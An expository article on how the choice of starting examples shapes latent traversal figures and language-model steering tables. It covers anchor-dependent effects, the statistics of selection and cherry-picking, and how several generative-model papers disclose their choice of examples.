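# How the choice of starting examples shapes latent traversal and steering figures

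## What traversal and steering figures show, and what their authors choose

Generative models are neural networks that produce images, text or other data. They store intermediate results as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Shifting one of these vectors a certain way often changes a recognisable property of the output, such as how far a face turns to the left or how angry a paragraph sounds. A direction is a vector in the same space that is meant to control one such property. Researchers usually present a direction in a figure, for which they take a few starting points, shift each along the direction, and show the outputs. For image generators, the result is a latent traversal, a row of pictures that change step by step. For language models, it is usually a steering table, which shows the model's ordinary text beside the text it produced after the shift.

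Each starting point, called an anchor, may be an image, a random seed or a prompt. The same direction can produce a clean change from some anchors and a poor one from others, so a reader who sees four clean rows needs to know how the authors chose those four anchors.

### How an image traversal is made

An image generator G turns a vector z, called a code, into a picture. The space of all codes is the model's latent space. To build a traversal, an author picks a starting code z, called the anchor, and a direction h, then computes G(z + s·h) for several values of the number s. The resulting pictures form one row, with the unchanged picture at s = 0. A second anchor gives a second row.

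The source of the code depends on the model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from it, so the starting example can be a real photograph. The direction is often a single dimension of the code. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) gives a simple example from a dataset of lemon photographs. The figure starts from three images (a good lemon, a bad lemon and an empty background) and moves dimension 2 of the code from −3.75 to 3.64, the lowest and highest values in the dataset, while the other dimensions stay fixed. The zoom level changes along each row, so dimension 2 encodes zoom.

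*β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) compares an ordinary VAE, using images of faces, with a version whose training puts extra weight, β, on keeping the code economical. Each row of the figure starts from a different seed image and varies one dimension of the code from −3 to 3. In the ordinary VAE, the dimension that turned the head also changed emotion, glasses and gender, which makes it entangled. With β at 250, the head turned without those other changes. A representation is disentangled when each dimension controls one property.

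In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator learns to make images from random codes while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. A basic GAN has no encoder, so the anchor is typically a random draw from a normal distribution. Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, showed that a random direction in such a space tends to change several things at once, which is why people look for better ones.

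Many recent image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. The anchor is the seed that fixes the noise, usually together with a text prompt. These models have no single short code to move, so authors often shift the network's internal activations instead, much as they do in language models.

### How a steering table is made

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model uses this stream to predict its next token, so editing the stream changes what the model does, as *VIAS* (2026) explains. Steering edits the stream at a chosen layer by replacing the activation x with x + α·v, where v is the direction and α the strength. The remaining layers then process the edited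 activation, and the model's weights don't change.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) run the model on the word "Love" and again on "Hate", record the activations at one layer each time, and subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiply the difference by a coefficient and add it at the same layer while the model reads a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Others average over many pairs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, for example, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) take the mean difference in activations between wanted and unwanted answers across a dataset.

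Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features match a recognisable concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, steer by clamping a single feature to a fixed value, turning the edited features back into an activation vector, adding back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and letting the model continue.

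Their printed examples also show what a good result would be in text. A direction has a clean effect from an anchor when the intended property changes and nothing else visibly does. One example comes fairly close. With an "Alcohol" feature clamped, the model was asked how to say "good evening" in French, and it correctly answered "Bonsoir" but added a warning about drinking. Another example falls short. With a "China" feature clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. A grading model gave both replies full marks for including the concept, but gave the Beijing reply zero for following the instruction.

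### One imaginary figure, choice by choice

Suppose a paper contains a figure for a "formality" feature. Each of its four rows shows one prompt, and its three columns show the model's output with the feature turned down, left alone, and turned up. All four rows look clean, and several decisions went into producing them.

The author first trained a sparse autoencoder, probably more than once, and kept one run. Because training starts from random values, another run could have produced a somewhat different dictionary. Researchers also choose which image models to keep, and they can do so by looking at traversals. Higgins and colleagues advise that, when a dataset has no labels, one can set β by inspecting what each dimension does to the images. This advice is reasonable, since on a synthetic dataset of simple shapes the values they picked by eye closely matched those that did best on their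 numerical score. But a traversal from a model chosen this way comes from a run that someone kept because its traversals looked good.

Authors then choose which direction to show. A figure has room for only one of the thousands of features in a dictionary. Voynov and Babenko learned 200 directions for their generator of celebrity faces, far more than a figure would normally include. Turner and colleagues tried different contrast pairs until they found ones that worked.

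Next the author needed prompts. A text message to a friend leaves plenty of room for added formality, but a clause in a contract leaves almost none, so even a good formality feature would look weak there. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021), a study of how people read such visualisations, reports this problem with a model of wavy lines. Participants struggled to see a change in frequency when the wave had low amplitude, because a nearly straight line looks the same at any frequency. An anchor can hide an effect in this way, and presumably a side effect too. The anchor matters in language models for another reason. A fixed vector can be reused in any context, but *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that its effect on the output depends on the activations already there and on what the later layers compute from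 them.

The author also chooses how far to push and in which direction. A short range may stop before side effects appear, while a long one may ruin the output. Voynov and Babenko found that a large enough shift makes the images from different codes almost identical. The range can also be asymmetrical. *Representation Without Control* (2026), which steered Google's small model Gemma 3 4B, used strengths of −50, 0, 50, 75, 100 and 150, so four of the five steered settings push the same way. It applied every setting to the same 648 prompts and compared each answer with the unsteered one, which is a fair design. But if a figure had only one steered column, a reader could not tell whether pushing the opposite way had any effect.

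Steering also requires choosing a layer and a strength that suits it. Tan and colleagues tried every layer on data set aside for this choice, then used layer 13 for one model and layer 21 for the other in all later experiments. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used layer 40, which left half the network to process the change. Such settings are harmless if the author fixes them before choosing the examples. They matter more if the author adjusts them separately for each row, because each prompt then appears at the strength that gives the best-looking result.

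Finally, a language model usually picks its next token partly at random, so the same prompt with the same steering can give different text each time, and someone has to choose which text to print. Turner and colleagues generated three completions per demonstration and disclose that their table of examples shows the pair they found most compelling. Greedy decoding removes this choice by always taking the most probable token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* used it so that any difference between two outputs would come from the steering strength alone, with a run at strength zero as the control. A basic GAN doesn't need this precaution because the same code always decodes to the same picture.

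Captions leave out most of these choices. Authors usually name the direction in the caption and often give the range, and for steering they tend to report the layer and strength somewhere in the paper. They usually don't report how many training runs, directions, anchors and sampled outputs they looked at before choosing the ones they published. For example, Higgins and colleagues give β and the range in the caption for their face images, but no rule for picking the seed images.

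### Showing that an effect exists, and showing that it is typical

A clean row can support the claim that the direction has a clean effect from at least one anchor, or the much stronger claim that it has a clean effect from most of the anchors a user would meet.

The clean rate r is the share of anchors in a population on which the direction has a clean effect. The population might be all codes drawn from a normal distribution or all prompts in a public collection. The claim that a clean effect exists requires only that r be above zero, while the claim that it is typical requires a high r, perhaps 0.9 or more, though the threshold is a matter of judgement. One chosen clean row shows that r is above zero but not that it is high, because an author who looks through enough anchors can find such a row whether r is 0.02 or 0.98.

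A clean rate is hard to interpret without knowing the population, the size of the push and who judged the results. A direction may be clean for small steps and entangled for large ones. GANs have an obvious population, the known distribution of codes used to train the generator, but prompts have no equivalent. Jørgensen and Hansen evaluated each feature on 20 instructions drawn at random from Alpaca-Eval, a standard collection of user requests, and their results may not carry over to other uses, such as legal drafting.

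Voynov and Babenko came close to measuring the clean rate. For each of eleven human assessors, they drew ten random codes as anchors, and for each direction they plotted all ten rows with s running from −8 to 8. The assessor judged whether the direction operated consistently across the codes and whether it affected a single factor that was easy to interpret. A direction scored 1 if both answers were yes and 0 otherwise. Most importantly, Voynov and Babenko did not pick the anchors themselves. But each assessor gave one mark for all ten rows together, so a direction that failed on one code might score the same as one that failed on none, and the clean rate cannot be recovered from the average score.

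Existence claims are still useful. Turner and colleagues remark that in most programs, adding numbers to a roughly chosen place in memory would produce nonsense, so even a handful of fluent steered completions was worth reporting. They say that steering vectors establish causality "at least in the limited set of contexts examined", but their wider hypothesis is that the direction for something like love against hate stays about the same "across a broad class of inputs". A table of good completions cannot support that claim about typical behaviour. They test it much more directly on random samples of 1,000 prompts. But the results are averages, and Tan and colleagues object that earlier steering work mostly looked at aggregate behaviour and did not study how much the effect varies between prompts.

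In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal steps by which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and say they cannot guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. Their tools gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. The sample is therefore biased toward prompts on which the tools worked, even if nobody picked examples for being flattering.

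This is why cherry-picking should be defined as showing the best-looking examples without saying so, whether or not it is deliberate. An author who develops a direction while watching its effect on three favourite prompts, and then prints those three, has selected them even without trying a fourth. An author who drops a confusing row to save space has also selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues selected theirs too, but they said so, so readers can give those examples less weight.

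Authors can also disclose one choice and not another, so it helps to ask about each separately. Jørgensen and Hansen picked their printed examples at random, included some failures, and released all the generated text. They also state that they chose the strengths to give a visible effect. Their examples are therefore a fair sample of prompts, but only at those chosen strengths.

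## Why effects differ between starting points, and what selection does to a figure

A direction's effect depends on the starting point because an image generator is nonlinear. An author can improve a figure by choosing which rows to show, and how much it improves depends on how often the effect is clean.

### The same push from different anchors

Suppose the code moves from an anchor z a small distance s along a direction h. To first order, the output changes by

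G(z + s·h) − G(z) ≈ s·J(z)h.

J(z) is the Jacobian, a table in which each entry gives the rate at which one output number changes as one coordinate of the code increases. The output numbers can be pixels or measured attributes such as head angle. The direction h stays the same in every row of a traversal figure, but the Jacobian depends on the anchor, so the effect does too. Only a linear generator would respond identically at every anchor. In *Latent Traversals in Generative Models as Potential Flows*, Song, Keller and colleagues (2023) use this approximation to search for directions that visibly change an image. The approximation also applies to steering, with the language model's later layers in place of G, though prompts add complications.

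A toy generator shows how much can go wrong. Its code has two numbers, z1 and z2, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and its output has two attributes:

a1 = z1 and a2 = z1·z2.

An author who wants to control a1 might use the direction that raises z1. Raising z1 by 1 always raises a1 by 1, but it also takes a2 from z1·z2 to (z1 + 1)·z2, a change of z2. This side effect is a tenth of the intended change from an anchor with z2 = 0.1, and twice the intended change from one with z2 = 2.

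Counting clean rows requires a threshold. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026), which studies edits to chest X-rays, calls an edit successful if the target attribute moves steadily while the other clinically relevant attributes stay stable. In the toy example, suppose "stable" means that a2 changes by less than 0.385, an arbitrary threshold that gives a round number. A row is then clean when z2 lies between −0.385 and 0.385. The probability of this, and so the clean rate, is 0.30, even though the direction controls a1 perfectly. With the same threshold, halving the step raises the clean rate to 0.56 and doubling it lowers the rate to 0.15.

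A direction that depends on the anchor can do better. From an anchor (z1, z2), the direction (1, −z2/z1) raises z1 and adjusts z2 to compensate, so to first order a2 doesn't change. Over a long straight walk a2 still drifts, changing by −s²·z2/z1 after a step of s. Recalculating the direction after every tiny step removes the drift by bending the path along the curve where z1·z2 is constant. Both methods fail at anchors where z1 = 0, because changing z2 there doesn't affect a2. Researchers have tried both anchor-specific directions and curved paths in real generators.

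### How far local directions agree

StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN, first converts its random code z into an intermediate code w, then generates the image from w. In *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021) calculated the Jacobian of that first conversion at many anchors. At each anchor they kept the directions in which w varies most, then measured the angles between the sets of directions from different anchors. The sets from two random anchors differed much more than those from two anchors only 0.1 apart in z, but less than two randomly generated sets would. Choi and colleagues conclude that the space is warped overall but has some global alignment, which would let a fixed direction work in part of the space.

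Wang and Ponce (2021), in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They used an automatic score of visible difference to measure how fast the picture changes along different directions at randomly chosen positions. They then tested whether the directions found at one position changed the picture at similar speeds at another. The average correlation was 0.934 in BigGAN, a generator of everyday objects and animals. In two versions of StyleGAN, it was 0.87 to 0.89 for the intermediate code and 0.64 to 0.73 for the random input code.

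These two results are compatible. Wang and Ponce compare speeds on a logarithmic scale, and the speeds span five to ten orders of magnitude. A high correlation means that a direction with a large effect at one anchor usually has a large effect at another, but the side effects can still differ. In the toy example, raising z1 always changes the picture substantially, while the side effect can be positive, negative or negligible.

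They also collected human ratings, which bear more directly on figures. Each of 185 participants saw sets of five randomly sampled images, all changed along the same direction, and rated the similarity of the five changes from 1 to 9. The ten directions with the largest effects averaged 6.72, against 6.42 for random directions outside the most influential part of the space and 6.12 for those with the smallest effects. The strongest directions were therefore slightly more consistent than the others. A consistent direction can still be entangled, for example if it makes every face both turn and smile.

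Papers on diffusion models also differ on how much an editing direction depends on the image it came from. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) argues that a direction is independent of the image, so it should produce the same edit on any image from the same distribution. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) computes directions from a single image and reports that they can transfer to others with similar results. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) starts from the premise that such directions apply only to individual samples. But it found that the directions of 100 samples overlapped heavily, especially the leading directions, and averaged the closest matches to get global directions.

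Other papers place conditions on reusing a direction at a different starting point. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) transfers a direction from one image to another only when the two have similar local structure, and it applies a geometric correction. *PolyGandr* (2026) warns that a direction's meaning may change from one region to another. Most likely, a few strong directions are shared widely and many weaker ones are not.

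### How fixed directions compare with paths that adapt

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues, in *Latent Transformations via NeuralODEs for GAN-based Image Editing*, give some of the clearest evidence that fixed directions fail from particular anchors. They trained a small network that gives a direction at every point of the latent space, so each edit follows a curve, and compared it with a fixed direction trained with the same objective. They tested both on two sets of computer-rendered scenes in which every factor, such as an object's colour or the camera's height, is known. For each anchor, they checked whether the target attribute reached the desired value and how much the other attributes varied during the edit. The fixed directions either didn't work in part of the latent space or disturbed the other attributes more than the curved edits did. This happens because the codes with and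 without an attribute can form differently shaped clouds, in which case no single shift carries every point of one cloud into the other.

They then asked 21 people to compare edits of photographic images, collecting about 1,000 responses for each of two datasets. On landscapes, the curved edits beat the matched fixed direction by 48 percentage points on achieving the change and by 31 on preserving the original image. On faces, the margins were only 10 and 5 points. An older fixed-direction method, InterFaceGAN, lost by 47 points on achieving the change in landscapes but won by 20 on preservation, because it often made no visible edit. A row of unchanged images has no side effects, so an effect should count as clean only if it includes the intended change. For smiles and bushy eyebrows, InterFaceGAN matched the curved method.

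In *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues tested a harder kind of edit, such as changing a person's hairstyle while preserving their identity. They calculated a good local direction at the anchor, then either followed it in a straight line or recalculated it at each step. They expected the straight path to lose identity at a rate that grows with the square of the distance, as in the toy example. Across 50 random seeds, with six paths of four steps each, recalculating preserved identity better without reducing the change in hair or facial geometry.

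But for age, pose, smile and gender, fixed global directions did about as well as the local method, which failed more often. The failures were most noticeable for gender, which often barely changes after a tiny step from the anchor. The Jacobian describes only the area right around the anchor, so it can miss a change that appears after a larger step.

A curved method can also win for reasons other than its curvature. In *WarpedGANSpace*, Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2022) learned paths whose direction varies with the code, and compared them with Voynov and Babenko's fixed directions over 100 codes. For paths of equal length, heads turned 43.66 degrees on the curved paths and 18.93 on the fixed ones. The curved paths were also usually modestly less entangled. For smiling, the intended attribute accounted for 0.61 of a curved path's measured correlations, against 0.57 for a fixed direction.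 But for race the fixed direction was slightly better, at 0.31 against 0.29.

Song and colleagues later found these paths so close to straight that they had to multiply the curved part by 200 to make it visible in a plot. Something else in the training may therefore explain much of the improvement. Their own paths bend more, although those for edits to a small region, such as eye size, were also nearly straight. To evaluate their paths, they trained a small classifier on a few image pairs and tested whether it could recognise which direction had produced each new pair, which is easier if a direction has the same effect from every anchor. On StyleGAN2, the classifier scored 48.54% for their paths, 39.20% for SeFa, which uses fixed directions, and 36.31% for WarpedGANSpace, so fixed directions beat one of the two curved methods.

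In text-to-image models, the effect of a push also depends on how much of the attribute the anchor already has. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) prompted the FLUX.1 models for ordered levels of an attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair. They compared the resulting activations with the straight line between the two extremes. On a scale where 0 means on the line and 1 means at right angles to it, the middle levels usually scored above 0.7. When they steered along a fixed direction, the hair stayed straight at first, then suddenly became curly.

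In one experiment, researchers replaced the fixed vector with one that depends on the activation's current position along a learned curve. On 600 held-out seeds per level, an automatic score of movement in the intended direction rose from 0.108 to 0.170, while overall visible change to the image fell slightly. The experiment doesn't isolate the effects of other differences between seeds, such as the person's pose or the background.

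In *GeoNaviDiff*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) go further and predict a separate direction for each source image and each denoising step. They point out that a direction that runs along the surface of valid states at one image generally doesn't do so at another. Their edits were more faithful and more localised than those of ten earlier methods. But those methods differ in many other ways, including the underlying generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting to the image.

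Fixed directions seem to work from most anchors for small, local changes to faces, but much less reliably for changes to a whole scene. These studies mostly report averages over anchors or scores for pooled images, so readers cannot calculate a clean rate from them. The 0.30 in the calculations below comes from the toy and is not an estimate for any real model.

### Six random rows and six picked rows

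Suppose a figure has six rows, all clean. The calculations assume that the author draws anchors independently from one stated population, that the author fixes the direction, the step size and the test for a clean row before looking at any output, and that everyone agrees on which rows pass.

If the author draws exactly six anchors and prints all of them, a direction with a clean rate of 0.3 produces six clean rows with probability 0.3⁶, or about 1 in 1,400. If the author instead draws 30 anchors and prints six clean ones, the figure could look the same, but the probability of getting at least six clean anchors is about 0.92 under the binomial distribution. On average, the author would need to draw only 20 anchors to find six clean ones.

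A reader can measure how strongly the figure favors a clean rate of 0.9 over one of 0.3 by calculating, under each rate, the probability that the author ends up with six clean rows to print. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and the reader should multiply their earlier odds of 0.9 against 0.3 by it.

| Anchors the author tried | Chance of six clean rows at a clean rate of 0.3 | Chance at a clean rate of 0.9 | Ratio in favour of 0.9 |
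|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.0007 | 0.53 | 729 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.998 | 21 to 1 |
| 15 | 0.28 | over 0.999 | 3.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.58 | over 0.999 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 30 | 0.92 | over 0.999 | 1.08 to 1 |

A reader who started out thinking the two rates equally likely would be 99.9% confident in the higher one after seeing six random clean rows, but should be only 52% confident if the six were picked from 30. Even trying ten anchors instead of six reduces the likelihood ratio from 729 to 21.

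The ratio for picked rows assumes that the reader knows how many anchors the author tried but not how many were clean. If the author also reported that nine of the 30 anchors were clean, the result would favour 0.3 over 0.9 by about 28 trillion to 1. The picked rows are weak evidence because the author left out the other 24. Readers usually don't know how many anchors the author tried either, so they can't tell which line of the table applies.

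The result also depends on the anchors being independent. Choi and colleagues found that neighbouring anchors have very similar local directions, so six anchors from one small region are closer to one observation than to six. In the toy example, if all six anchors had almost the same z2, their rows would nearly always be all clean or all unclean, and the chance of six clean rows would be close to 0.30 instead of 0.0007.

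### What a small random figure leaves open

If six randomly chosen rows are all clean, that is good evidence against a clean rate of 0.3, but it does not show that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of six clean rows is (1 − f)⁶, which stays above 5% until f reaches about 0.39. That value is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate. A direction that fails from more than a third of its anchors could therefore still produce six clean rows by chance.

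Adding rows lowers the bound slowly. Ten clean rows, the number that each assessor saw per direction in Voynov and Babenko's study, would lower it to 26%. To rule out a failure rate of 5% at the same confidence, an author needs 59 clean rows. A single failure raises the requirement to 93 rows. Few papers have space to print that many, but an author can report the count in one sentence. These calculations still assume that the anchors are independent and that the author fixed the test in advance.

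A small figure with randomly chosen rows can also make a good direction look worse than it is. With a clean rate of 0.9, about 47% of figures with six random rows would contain at least one bad row. The direction may then seem worse than another shown with six hand-picked rows, even if the other has a much lower clean rate.

### Random anchors don't fix selection among directions

An author can draw the anchors at random and still mislead by choosing the direction afterwards. Suppose a method produces 200 directions, as Voynov and Babenko's did for celebrity faces. Assume that every one has a clean rate of 0.3 and that their results are independent. The author tests each on six random anchors and publishes any direction with six clean rows. The chance that at least one passes is

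1 − (1 − 0.3⁶)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.14.

So there is about a 14% chance of a perfect figure with random anchors, even though none of the directions is any good. The results may not be independent, particularly if the author uses the same six anchors for every direction. Even then, the probability cannot exceed 200 × 0.3⁶, or about 15%, and it may be much lower. The number of rows matters more than dependence does. With four rows per direction, the same calculation, assuming independence, gives 80%.

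Poor directions can still pass by chance when the set also contains good ones, as a real set will. Suppose two of the 200 directions have a clean rate of 0.9 and the other 198 have a rate of 0.3. With four random anchors each, an average of 1.3 good directions and 1.6 poor ones would pass, so more than half of the perfect figures would show a poor direction. With six anchors, the averages are about 1.1 good directions and 0.14 poor ones, so the extra rows remove most of the false successes. The extra rows would help less with a sparse autoencoder, which can have thousands of directions to search.

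An author can avoid this selection effect by using one set of anchors to choose a direction, then drawing a new set and reporting every row from it. A direction with a clean rate of 0.3 has a 0.0007 probability of producing clean rows from all six new anchors, whether the author searched through two directions or 20,000. This assumes that the new anchors are independent of those used in the search, that the author has already settled the training run, the step size and the test for a clean row, and that the author draws the new set only once. Redrawing until all six rows are clean would bring back the selection effect.

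## What published papers say about how their examples were chosen

Papers with traversal figures often don't state how the starting images were chosen, which limits how much a reader can learn from the figures. The omission doesn't prove cherry-picking, since the researchers may have used the first few images in the dataset or thought the choice too minor to mention.

### The early autoencoder figures

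Higgins and colleagues gave no rule for choosing the seed images in their β-VAE figures. Those figures compare β-VAE with other methods, including InfoGAN, a GAN trained so that a few of its code variables have recognisable effects. For the faces and chairs, Higgins and colleagues reprinted pictures from the InfoGAN paper, so the anchors and directions shown for InfoGAN had already been selected for that paper. This may have flattered InfoGAN, since authors tend to print good examples. It also means that the methods start from different pictures, and that any factor left out of the InfoGAN paper is missing from the comparison. Higgins and colleagues list skin colour, image saturation and age or gender as extra factors that β-VAE found and that "are not reported in the InfoGAN paper". InfoGAN may have learned some of these factors even though the paper did not show them.

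The appendix shows more examples, with traversals of every informative dimension from many seed images for chairs and celebrity faces. A dimension counts as informative when the codes that the encoder assigns to images differ clearly from the standard normal distribution, which an author can calculate without looking at any pictures. Showing every informative dimension largely removes the choice among directions. The paper still doesn't state how the seeds were chosen, but picking flattering ones is harder when there are many and every direction has to look good.

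Starting images can also influence which model is chosen. Higgins and colleagues used a β of 4 for simple shapes, 5 for chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for celebrity photographs. They report a numerical disentanglement score only for the shapes, so they may well have chosen the other values by inspecting traversals, as they advise for unlabelled data. Their example of such an inspection is a figure whose traversals start from "an image from the dataset". If an author tunes β on traversals from certain images and then prints traversals from the same images, the figure partly shows what the model was selected for. Printing traversals from other images would at least give readers starting points that played no part in the tuning.

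How much should a reader discount a figure with no stated rule? Take the earlier example of six clean rows, which favour a clean rate of 0.9 over 0.3 by 729 to 1 if the author printed the first six anchors drawn, but by only 1.08 to 1 if the author picked them from 30. Let q be the reader's probability that the author printed the first six. The likelihood ratio is then

[0.53q + (1 − q)] / [0.0007q + 0.92(1 − q)].

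The ratio is about 1.7 at q = 0.5, about 6 at q = 0.9, and only 54 at q = 0.99. Even a reader who trusts the author almost completely can therefore lose most of the evidence, because a poor direction is much more likely to yield six clean rows with selection than without it. For a reader who starts at 90% trust, one believable sentence saying that these are the first six anchors would make the evidence more than a hundred times stronger.

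Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced β-TCVAE, which penalises statistical dependence between the dimensions of the code, in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. Their main face figure shows four of the 15 attributes they found, and the others are in an appendix. They don't explain why they chose those four or how they chose the faces. But they do explain in the caption that some attributes appear on only one side of a dimension, "so we show a one-sided traversal", and that the β-VAE rows are the "most semantically similar" dimensions available.

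A row that shows only one direction of a traversal can hide entanglement. Chen and colleagues label one traversal "Mustache (shared with Glasses)" and another "Glasses (shared with Mustache)", though only in their appendix. Smile and shadow form a similar pair. The labels apparently mean that a single dimension adds a moustache when it moves one way and glasses when it moves the other, so either row alone could suggest that the dimension controls only one property.

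The matching rule gives β-VAE its best chance at each attribute, but the attributes all come from β-TCVAE's list. If β-VAE had captured an attribute that β-TCVAE missed, the figure would not show it.

Chen and colleagues moved some latent dimensions up to six standard deviations from the mean to see whether the effect would extend to unusual faces. They report that β-VAE struggled to produce complete baldness or a narrow face at that range. A draw from a standard normal distribution lands that far out about twice in a billion tries, so this is a legitimate test of extrapolation, but it doesn't show how the methods compare on ordinary codes.

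Chen and colleagues also give evidence that the effect of a published direction can depend on the starting example. Higgins and colleagues had presented chair leg style as a factor that only β-VAE discovered, but Chen and colleagues found that β-VAE's change of leg style "does not seem to be consistent for all chairs". A figure showing a few well-chosen chairs would hide this inconsistency. However, Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing method and didn't report how many chairs were affected, and another training run could have behaved differently.

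Both papers introduced numerical scores that don't depend on the choice of anchors. Chen and colleagues calculate their score, the mutual information gap, over the whole dataset. It measures how much more information the best dimension carries about a known factor, such as position, than the second-best dimension does. It requires images whose true factors are known, so they applied it to synthetic shapes and synthetic faces. For the chairs and the celebrity photographs, they compared the methods using pictures.

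### Searching by hand

Larger generators gave authors many more directions to choose from. In *GANSpace* (2020), Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues drew a million random codes from StyleGAN2's intermediate space and found their principal components, the directions along which the codes vary most. Some components were entangled. The second, for example, turned the head and also changed the apparent gender, but applying it only to the generator's first three layers made the rotation purer. Their notation therefore describes an edit as a component plus a range of layers.

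The face model has 512 components and 18 layers. Each edit applies one component to a run of consecutive layers, and there are 171 such runs, which gives 87,552 possible edits, many of them near-duplicates. Härkönen and colleagues explored them in an interactive program, where a user chooses the layers, moves sliders, watches the picture change and names any edit that looks useful. Their "white hair" edit is component 57 applied to layers 7 to 9. They call their main display "a selection of interpretable edits", and they state that they manually found the edits used in a comparison with earlier methods.

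That comparison reverses the selection in Chen and colleagues' figure, because the earlier, supervised methods fixed the list of attributes and Härkönen and colleagues had to find matches. They acknowledge in the caption that some of their edits were more entangled than the older ones, and that some strong effects introduced inconsistencies. In the supplement, they also print the first 20 components for several models, in order of variance, beside 20 random directions. Nobody chose those 20 components for their looks, so they give a better idea of what the method produces before a person searches the results.

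The supplement also reports that most edits "work across different starting images in a predictable way", and that head rotation worked on every head tested. It doesn't give the number of heads, so this is favourable but unquantified evidence about the clean rate. It illustrates four edits whose results depend on the face: baldness, makeup, white hair and wrinkles. The wrinkle edit ages adults but has no significant effect on a child, and makeup has little or no effect on male faces. These failures are systematic, so a figure whose anchors were all adult women could make both edits look reliable.

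Truncation is a less visible choice. This common setting pulls each random code towards the average code. Härkönen and colleagues mention a value of 0.7 for one edit, which means the code keeps 70% of its distance from the average. Truncation usually makes the pictures more regular but less varied. Even anchors drawn at random then come from a narrower population than the full one.

### Authors who state their selection

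Ngo, Laabid and colleagues (2022), in *The Transitive Information Theory and its Application to Deep Generative Models*, describe their anchors more exactly. They compared several autoencoders, including their own SemafoVAE, which learns from a small number of labels. For one set of figures, they drew a random code and moved it along each dimension. They couldn't request a particular class of image from some of the models, so they kept drawing until they got the one they wanted, such as a 9 among handwritten digits or trousers among pictures of clothing. They did no filtering for a third dataset, of coloured 3D shapes.

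This redrawing rule is fairly harmless because it applies to the starting picture, before anyone has moved the code, so it doesn't favour codes whose traversals look good. If a model produces all ten digits equally often, finding a 9 takes ten draws on average. The rule does limit the examples to codes that produce a recognisable 9, which leaves out the blurry pictures that a weak model may generate often. The same two classes appear in the paper's other traversal figures, so the aim was probably to keep the figures comparable.

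The number of anchors is the bigger problem. Ngo and colleagues describe drawing one code and traversing its dimensions, so every row starts from the same point. From these rows they conclude that all the models trained without labels mixed up digits and writing styles, while SemafoVAE kept the digit a 9. But if a dimension's only row is clean, its failure rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Likewise, one bad row from a rival model shows only that the model sometimes fails.

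For figures that start from real images, one paper reports picking one test example at random and displaying the six dimensions that varied most and correlated with the known factors. Its digit models had 32 dimensions.

In *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, Vemishetty and Arora (2025) trained autoencoders on simple white shapes as a tool for judging image generators. They ran traversals on every dimension and say openly that they printed "some of the more meaningful traversals we could find". The figures include clean dimensions, dimensions that do nothing, and dimensions that change several factors at once, so they look less cherry-picked than that phrase suggests. Vemishetty and Arora also state that they did not achieve pure disentanglement.

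Vemishetty and Arora don't report how many traversals fell into each of these three kinds. They had already sorted the traversals, and each autoencoder had only eight or ten dimensions, so a small table would have been enough. The omission matters little to their main argument, which is about whether image generators follow prompts and doesn't depend on clean traversals.

| Paper | Starting points | Directions |
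|---|---|---|
| Higgins and colleagues | Several seed images, no rule stated | Selected factors in the main figures, all informative dimensions in the appendix |
| Chen and colleagues | No rule stated | Four of 15 attributes in the main face figure, with the most similar β-VAE dimensions |
| Härkönen and colleagues | No rule stated, more faces in the supplement | Edits found by hand, first 20 components in the supplement |
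| Ngo and colleagues | A random test image or code, sometimes redrawn to get a class | Six dimensions chosen by variation and correlation, in the figures that start from real images |
| Vemishetty and Arora | No rule stated | "More meaningful" examples, including failures |

All five groups say something about how they chose directions, but only Ngo and colleagues give a rule for choosing starting points. This is probably because authors regard the direction as their result and the starting point as background. Five papers are too few, and too far from a random sample, to show how common this omission is.

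### Selection in the numbers

Numerical scores can be selected too. For the disentanglement scores in the β-VAE paper, Higgins and colleagues trained ten copies of each model and scored each copy three times, because training runs differ. They then discarded the lowest 15 of the 30 scores and reported the rest. They explained that a few runs had diverged during training, but the rule removes 15 scores regardless of how many runs diverged.

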